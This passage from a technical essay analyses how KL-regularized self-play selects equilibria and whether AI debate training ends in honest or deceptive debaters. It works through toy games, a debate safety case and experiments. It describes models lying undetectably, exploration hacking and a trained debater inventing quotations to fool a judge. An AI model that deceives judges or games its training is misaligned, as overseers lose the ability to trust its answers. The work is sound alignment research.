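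*The Curvature Shadow* instead suggests that the gap comes from the way sequential games weight the penalty, because its four matrix games show no gap. But those games also have no unused replies, so the result fits either explanation, and the careless-opponent game is a matrix game that does have a gap. The paper's main formula can't distinguish the explanations either. It relates the gap to the shortfall in entropy through the curvature of the entropy at its maximum, and this relation holds for any point near a smooth maximum, regardless of why the players ended up there.

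Leal found further disagreement with the conjecture when starting from other references. In Kuhn poker, as the initial reference leaned more towards betting, the final bluffing rate rose and then fell, while the projection's bluffing rate kept rising.

### Choosing an equilibrium through the reference

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, September 2026) tests whether a trainer can choose the equilibrium by choosing the reference policy. In five games, Leal set the reference to a chosen equilibrium and trained from a different starting policy. With a moving reference, the players ended an average of 0.007 from the chosen equilibrium, with a median exploitability of 0.00005. In Kuhn poker, a policy that started at a bluffing rate of 0.05 with its reference at 0.30 ended at 0.300. With the two rates swapped, it ended at 0.050.

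Choosing references that already form an equilibrium is a useful recipe, but it is an easy test for the conjecture to pass. Neither player can gain by leaving the references, and each would incur a penalty for doing so. The references are therefore the regularized equilibrium at every temperature, and no early mistakes by the opponent need to accumulate.

References outside the optimal set are harder. Leal held 75 of them fixed and compared the results with the references' reach-weighted projections. The fitted line had a slope of 0.969, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the average error was 0.012. But the policies were far from equilibrium, with exploitabilities between 0.08 and 0.25. In a sweep with one such reference, lowering the penalty weight from 2.0 to 0.35 moved the selected probability from 0.311 to 0.162, close to the predicted 0.152, and cut exploitability from 0.25 to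 0.085. At a penalty weight of 0.25, the run became unstable and the probability fell to 0.041.

Step size caused failures that were harder to spot. With the default step size, training didn't converge in two of the games. In matching pennies with a safe action, the runs came close to equilibrium but scattered along the optimal set, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 between random seeds, so a single run could match the predicted value by chance. Reducing the step size to a quarter of the default fixed all of these cases.

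It didn't fix the misses near the edge of the three-row game's optimal set. With a target of p = 0.32, the method ended near 0.186, and with a target of 0.28 it ended near 0.196. Both endpoints were equilibria to eight decimal places. Every column of that game appears in the opponent's optimal strategy, so exact updates would have kept the nearest equilibrium the same once the influence of the starting policy had faded. The misses probably occur because the software only approximates each update, by fitting the policy to it with a few gradient steps.

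Both studies are single-author preprints. Their games have at most 12 decision situations, and the algorithms use exact payoffs without sampling. The only neural networks, which Leal tried on Kuhn poker, have fewer than 800 parameters.

### End points of language-model self-play

In Nash preference learning, two copies of a language model answer the same prompt, and each copy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its answer. Only some papers on this game specify which equilibrium training reaches.

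At a positive temperature, the original method reaches the unique equilibrium of the penalized game. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this equilibrium as the method's aim and adds that the last policy converges only if the updates are conservative. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove that simple self-play with a parameterized policy also converges to this equilibrium. The proof requires a penalty weight above a threshold, which depends on how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. Simple self-play therefore has no convergence guarantee at the low temperatures where the selection theorem applies.

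They remove the threshold by penalizing divergence from two policies, the original reference ρ and the policy from the previous round. If the weights are τ and κ, the solution of a round is

log x_i = (τ log ρ_i + κ log x_i(previous) + u_i) / (τ + κ) + constant.

Once the policy stops changing, x equals its previous value, the κ terms cancel, and the softmax equation at temperature τ remains. The previous policy stabilizes training without affecting the end point, because the original reference never moves. In the careless-opponent game, the debater would lose the honesty it gained from early mistakes. The proof covers only the idealized version, whereas the version that Tiapkin and colleagues apply to language models replaces the previous policy with a running average of the parameters.

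Chen and colleagues also identify the point their method converges to, but they assume every response appears in some equilibrium, whereas a language model can write endless responses that no good player would use. Suppose two answers are tied in equilibrium, and one does better against gibberish. That answer gains probability while the opponent still produces some gibberish, and keeps it afterward. Chen and colleagues tested their method on games with 10 and 100 actions, but lacked the resources to reproduce the result on a language model.

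Other guarantees don't establish which equilibrium training reaches. The sequence of policies that Yu and colleagues analyse converges to "a Nash equilibrium" if an equilibrium with full support exists, but their practical algorithm has no guarantee. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that if self-play by gradient ascent converges, the limit is an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), most existing analyses concern how quickly the players compute an equilibrium.

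### Checks to run

The first thing to check is exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against the policy, because a policy far from equilibrium can't be close to the selected one. For a large model, the trainer can freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. That opponent's gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, so a small gain is weak evidence that the policy is near equilibrium. Even an exploitability of exactly zero wouldn't show which equilibrium training had reached.

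Running training with several seeds reveals the scatter that Leal found in matching pennies. Varying the starting policy separately from the reference policy also helps, because if the result changes with the starting policy, the penalty isn't controlling the selection.

The check also needs runs at several temperatures, with smaller step sizes at lower temperatures. With a fixed reference, the results should approach the projection as the temperature falls, and the total divergence from the references should level off along with the behaviour. With a moving reference, all temperatures should give the same end point if Leal's conjecture holds for the game. A difference such as 0.573 at τ = 0.2 and 0.702 at τ = 1 means early play has influenced the outcome.

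Finally, the trainer can run the same code on games with known answers. The three-row game is a good test of step size, since any method that reaches the projection must give p ≈ 0.218 from a uniform reference. The trainer should also run the careless-opponent game, because the three-row game has no unused replies. In that game, starting from uniform references, a method that reaches the projection ends at 50% honesty, a moving reference at τ = 1 ends at 70%, and CFR ends at 100%. Repeating it with an opponent whose carelessness favours lies shows whether the same code can drift towards deception.

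## Judging whether the limit of a debate is honest

It matters which optimal strategy the debaters reach only if some are less honest than others. It would matter little in a debate that met the standard of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which requires almost all answers to be correct in every equilibrium. They prove a guarantee of this kind for the prover-estimator debate protocol.

### Guarantees for every equilibrium

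In earlier protocols, a debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the opponent chooses one to dispute. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but no known method finds the factors quickly. In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which one to dispute.

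In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question and splits her argument into subclaims. Her opponent, the estimator Bob, only has to give a probability for each one. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits the subclaim further. In the last round, a human judges a subclaim directly. Alice gains if Bob's later estimates or the human's verdict differ from his probability in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction. Suppose Alice claims that each of ten intervals contains no factor, when one of them does and nobody knows which. Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false, and Alice then gains little by disputing any of his probabilities.

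The guarantee requires arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to errors in their subclaims. An argument is stable with constant s if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most sε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the claim that most studies find the drug works has s = 4.

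If Alice is honest and splits her argument d times, she earns at least 1/s^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. With computational effort comparable to hers, Bob can limit her average earnings, whether or not she is honest, to little more than 1/s^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. He can do this even if her argument is unstable, so the protocol doesn't reward a false argument, though it may reject a true one that is unstable.

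Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their conclusion for Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice commits first, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that she can answer every subclaim correctly and her arguments are stable. Each of these conditions may fail on at most a fraction ε/s^(d+1) of questions, and neither player may be able to gain that much by deviating.

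With s = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if neither player can gain as much as about 0.00004. The guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/256, or about 0.004. At temperatures well above 0.004, a payoff difference this small barely changes the reference's odds of right and wrong answers.

In a zero-sum game where Alice may randomize, committing first does not lower the payoff she can guarantee, so her exact Stackelberg strategies are her optimal strategies. However, the proof fixes one strategy for Alice before constructing Bob's reply. The vanishing-regularization limit is usually a mixture of strategies, so the theorem applies to it only if Bob has an equally good reply to the mixture as a whole.

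Even then, the penalty can affect the remaining 5% of answers. If different equilibria give wrong answers to different questions, the reference influences which wrong answers remain in the limit, and these may all concern the same subject. A correct answer can also come with a misleading argument, since the theorem covers only the answer. The theorem also defines correctness through human judgements, so a falsehood that people reliably believe counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the open problems.

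### The debate safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
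2. In every such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate that error rate.

To support the first claim, the developer would need a proof that policies with realistic computing power can form such an equilibrium. The developer would also need to show that training has converged to a local equilibrium and that this equilibrium is approximately global. Evidence of convergence could be that more training brings diminishing returns.

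Buhl and colleagues have little evidence for that last step. Algorithms can solve small games of this type in polynomial time, but this is little evidence about training neural networks. They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. They call this view mostly a hunch and leave the box for its evidence blank. They also don't know how to guarantee that a model has explored enough, which they describe as a major gap.

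If the safety case's second claim is true, it needs no theory of equilibrium selection. If only some equilibria are honest, the developer must show that training reaches one of those. Diminishing returns and low exploitability can't show this, because a dishonest equilibrium has them too.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, because a developer can't tell where the reward signal fails. The same caution is appropriate for a KL limit. If the policy can vary by question, a 4% rate of deception may mean a 4% chance of deception on every question, or constant deception on one topic that makes up 4% of questions. When honest and deceptive answers tie, the reference determines which. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a research paper could mislead even if all its claims are true, and that a debate about their truth might not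 catch this.

### Three kinds of deception

A lie vanishes in the limit if even one optimal opponent makes it earn less than the game's value, because then, by the survival test from earlier, no optimal strategy uses it. This holds even if the opponent that the debater meets in the limit doesn't punish the lie.

If no optimal opponent punishes a lie, some optimal strategy tells it with positive probability, and so does the limit strategy when the reference has full support. If conditioning the reference on the actions that survive in the limit gives an optimal strategy, the odds of the lie against honesty are the same in the limit as in the reference. Otherwise, the reference odds are multiplied by a tilt.

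Optimal play can also require deception. In Kuhn poker, the second player's only optimal strategy is to bluff with the jack one third of the time after a pass. A debate can have the same structure. Suppose a debater either states a claim honestly or exaggerates it, and the opponent either challenges the claim or concedes:

| | Challenge | Concede |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | −1 | 1 |

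If the debater were always honest, the opponent would always concede, and the debater would then gain by exaggerating. The debater's only optimal strategy is to exaggerate one third of the time, so this is the limit for every full-support reference, however rarely the reference exaggerates.

A harsher penalty reduces the exaggeration without ending it. If the debater loses c instead of 1 when a challenge succeeds, the debater exaggerates with probability 1/(2 + c), and the opponent challenges with the same probability. With c = 8, both rates fall to 10%.

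### The probe-or-accept game

Vanishing and persistent lies can occur in the same game. Suppose a debater can be honest, tell a lie that no opponent can expose, or tell a lie that an opponent can expose by probing. The opponent either probes the answer or accepts it:

| | Probe | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Undetectable lie | 0 | 0 |
| Detectable lie | −1 | 0.5 |

If the opponent probes with probability q, the detectable lie earns 0.5 − 1.5q on average. The game's value is 0, so the opponent plays optimally by probing at least one third of the time. Against an optimal opponent who probes more often than that, the detectable lie loses on average, so no optimal debater tells it. Any mix of honesty and the undetectable lie is optimal for the debater.

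Suppose the debater's reference policy gives honesty probability 0.90, the undetectable lie 0.04 and the detectable lie 0.06. Conditioning on the first two gives a limit of about (0.957, 0.043, 0). Deception falls from 10% to 4.3% in total, but the undetectable lie rises from 4% to 4.3%. The odds of the undetectable lie against honesty are 4 to 90 at every temperature.

The opponent's reference affects how quickly the detectable lie disappears, but not the debater's limit. A reference that probes half the time is already optimal, so the opponent also probes half the time in the limit. Against this opponent the detectable lie earns −0.25, and its probability falls like exp(−0.25/τ).

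If the opponent's reference probes only 5% of the time, the nearest optimal strategy probes exactly one third of the time. At that rate, the detectable lie earns as much as honesty. The opponent raises its rate of probing only because the debater still tells the detectable lie occasionally. Writing D for the probability of that lie, the opponent gains 1.5D by probing instead of accepting. The odds of probing are 1 to 19 under the reference and 1 to 2 in the limit, so at low temperatures the odds formula gives

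log(1/2) ≈ log(1/19) + 1.5D/τ,

and therefore D ≈ 1.5τ. Solving the equations at several temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Detectable lie, if the opponent's reference probes 50% | Detectable lie, if it probes 5% | Probing, if it probes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0041 | 0.132 | 0.276 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.074 | 0.326 |
| 0.01 | below 0.000001 | 0.0153 | 0.343 |
| 0.001 | below 0.000001 | 0.0015 | 0.336 |
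| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

At a temperature of 0.1, a debater facing the more trusting opponent tells the detectable lie 13% of the time, more than twice as often as under its own reference. If the opponent's reference probed only one time in a million, D would be about 8.7τ at low temperatures, or nearly 9% at τ = 0.01.

If the opponent never tries probing, which exploration hacking could cause, the detectable lie always earns 0.5, and the debater always tells it in the limit. One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to hold the debater fixed and train the opponent further. If the opponent learned to probe, the debater's payoff would fall from 0.5 to −1, which would expose the problem. The test could never reveal the undetectable lie, which earns 0 against every opponent.

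### Reasons to expect honesty

The limit stays as close to the reference as optimal play allows, so a developer who hopes to get an honest debater from an honest reference needs to know how honest the reference is. The graders who measure this may miss the same lies as the debate's judge. In the probe-or-accept game, a grader who catches only detectable lies would rate 94% of the reference's answers honest. After training, the grader would rate every answer honest, although 4.3% would still be lies.

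Lying may also make a debater less persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four language models' views on subjective questions, then had the models debate those questions with a weaker model as judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own views. If a liar has this disadvantage against every opponent, honesty and deception don't tie, and deception vanishes in the limit. A disadvantage that appears only against poor opponents may not be enough to eliminate deception, as the careless-opponent game showed.

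The same experiments also gave less encouraging results. When another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own views higher, especially for clarity and relevance. Models that could choose a side also tended to pick the one that matched a description of the judge, even when it contradicted their own view. A debater that is more persuasive when sincere can therefore still argue insincerely if the judge's opinions make that more rewarding.

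A protocol can also break ties in favour of honesty, as prover-estimator debate does by giving correct answers a guaranteed reward. This works if the reward depends on the truth and is large enough relative to the temperature. If the final human verdict is wrong, the protocol rewards the wrong answer, and a lower temperature makes the debater respond more strongly to that reward.

### Reasons to expect some deception

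Debaters can exploit judges' cognitive biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined written explanations from people who had judged debates. Of these explanations, 196 concerned debates in which one side used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias, and the judges sided with that debater in 121 of them (62%). This suggests that arguments can win votes for reasons unrelated to the truth, but it doesn't measure how often lying wins, because a debater can also use such an argument to support a true answer. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although the samples were small.

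Using several judges may help if their blind spots differ. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of judges that discussed a debate before deciding. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than mistaken minorities corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Adding more judges of the same kind could therefore make a shared blind spot worse.

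A lie that ties with honesty never disappears from a language model with full support, but it may be very rare. Whether rare lies are acceptable depends on how many answers the model gives and how much harm each lie can do. A model that answers ten million questions a day and lies in one of every 100,000 answers tells about 100 lies a day.

When a debate has several turns, deceptive openings can be more common in the limit than in the reference if the reference's behaviour needs less change to continue well after a deceptive opening than after an honest one. In the earlier two-step example, this raised the share of deceptive openings from 10% to 31%. The same effect makes the limit more honest than the reference when the reference's usual behaviour is enough to defend true statements but has to change to keep a false story consistent. An assessor therefore has to measure how the reference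 continues after both honest and deceptive openings.

### What debate experiments show about ties

Most debate experiments report how often the judge chooses the correct answer. If one debater defends a correct answer and the other a wrong one, this is the honest debater's win rate, and 50% means the two debaters win equally often. "Honest" here means only that the debater defends the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model believes.

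In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. The table shows how often judges in the two studies were right before and after a debate:

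| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, unfamiliar topics | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, unfamiliar topics | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar topics | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar topics | 85% | 79% |
| Individual people, COVID-19 claims | 63% | 70% |

The honest debater won most debates in every row, but the results for individual people on unfamiliar topics don't rule out a true win rate of 50%. Carro and colleagues report a significant improvement over the judges' earlier answers, not over 50%. The study had 507 participants in five experiments, or about 100 in each. With 100 judgements, a win rate of 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

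An average win rate also can't show how many questions are ties. Honest debaters would win 57.6% of debates if they won 57.6% of the time on every question, or if they always won on 15.2% of questions and the judges tossed a coin on the rest. In the first case, honesty has an advantage on every question, so deception vanishes as the temperature falls. In the second, most questions are exact ties, and on those the debater still deceives as often as the reference does. To tell these cases apart, experimenters need to repeat debates on each question and report the results by question.

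*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives one explanation of when ties remain. On code and logic tasks, a critic helped the judge only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Debate had no effect in two pairings of models where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked much less once a critic took part. With such a judge, probing in the probe-or-accept game would no longer expose the detectable lie.

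The debaters in these experiments are fixed, but training can change the win rates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained against each other. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned to play both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who argued that her solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged them. When Alice trained alone, she learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When she trained with Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then declined much less. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

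Training removed some lies and rewarded others. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction because wrong answers lost. But when they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When they also told Bob to mislead the judge, training didn't correct his bluffs. Such lies score higher than honesty rather than tying with it, so a lower temperature would encourage them.

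Ties can also come from the rules of the game. The judge only had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, so a sound solution and a flawed one that reached the same answer could earn the same reward. A KL limit would then keep their relative odds the same as in the reference policy. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training Alice alone. One possible reason is that a draw can give a lie and its refutation the same payoff, but the draws may have hurt training for other reasons.

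Breaking ties doesn't necessarily favour honesty. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each player's reward was their share of the votes. Bob's quibbles about the wording of problems sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Under majority rule, quibbling would have earned him little more than conceding, but rewarding each vote gave it an advantage, and Bob learned to quibble even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions.

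Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm, so their results are more informative about the payoffs of debate than about which equilibrium a KL penalty would select.

### Checks for an assessor

An assessor should examine the debater's optimal strategies before considering the reference. In a small game, two linear programs find the lowest and highest total probability of deception among these strategies. If both are zero, every equilibrium is honest, whichever one is selected. If the lowest is above zero, optimal play requires deception, and no full-support reference can prevent it. In the exaggeration game, both are one third. In the probe-or-accept game, they are zero and one, so an assessor can't tell from the optimal set alone how honest the debater will be.

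A language-model debate has no payoff matrix to solve, but the assessor can train one debater to deceive and another to be honest on the same questions, each against an opponent that trains to beat it. The assessor can then compare the two debaters' win rates on each question. The reference policy matters most on near ties, where the difference in win rates is small compared with the temperature.

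On those questions, the assessor needs to measure how often the reference deceives, using a better test than the judge's verdict. The assessor could use questions whose answers the assessor knows and the judge doesn't. In debates with several turns, the assessor should also measure how easily the reference continues from honest and deceptive openings. Finally, the assessor should measure how often the opponent's reference challenges false claims, because the probe-or-accept game shows how long detectable lies can last when such challenges are rare.

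Checking whether training reached the predicted limit is worthwhile only after that. The check consists of measuring exploitability and comparing several temperatures. If the trainer used a moving reference, early mistakes by the opponent may have changed the end point, so the projection of the first reference no longer reliably predicts it.

### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to give honesty a strictly higher payoff than deception against every opponent. In the probe-or-accept game, suppose the trainer investigates a random 1% of answers thoroughly enough to expose even the undetectable lie, and deducts 1 whenever an investigation finds one. This lowers the lie's expected payoff by 0.01, and its probability goes to zero in the limit. At a temperature of 0.002, the odds of the lie relative to honesty fall from about 4.4% to 0.03%. The investigation has to find lies that the judge misses.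 Rewarding answers that merely sound honest would also reward convincing lies.

In the exaggeration game, the trainer has to change the payoff for a claim that nobody challenges. If an unchallenged exaggeration earns −0.1 instead of 1, honesty is better whether or not the opponent challenges the claim, and exaggeration disappears. This again requires a judge or an audit that can recognize exaggeration without the opponent's help.

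A better judge can turn an undetectable lie into one that an opponent can expose, and even an imperfect improvement helps. If probing lowers the lying debater's payoff by 0.05 on average, the lie vanishes in the limit. With the opponent whose reference probes 5% of the time, the lie's odds against honesty are already about 0.8% at a temperature of 0.01. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests checking before deployment that the critic classifies answers better than the judge and that the judge will verify the critic's claims.

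The rules of the debate can also help a weak judge. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, letting Alice reply to Bob partly made up for weakening the judge. Limiting Bob's criticism to 150 words stopped him from winning through length, but left him less room to explain subtle errors.

If nobody can make the payoffs differ between a lie and the truth, the remaining option is to use a reference that is less likely to lie. Without a tilt, halving the reference's odds of telling the undetectable lie halves the odds of that lie in the limit. The trainer can try to lower the reference's odds by removing deceptive examples from its fine-tuning data, if someone can identify them.

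The opponent needs a different reference, one that readily challenges claims. If the same model plays both roles, separate instructions can give the debater a truthful reference and the opponent a suspicious one. In the probe-or-accept game at a temperature of 0.1, raising the opponent's reference rate of probing from 5% to 50% cuts the rate of the detectable lie from 13% to 0.4%, but it doesn't change the odds of the undetectable lie relative to honesty.
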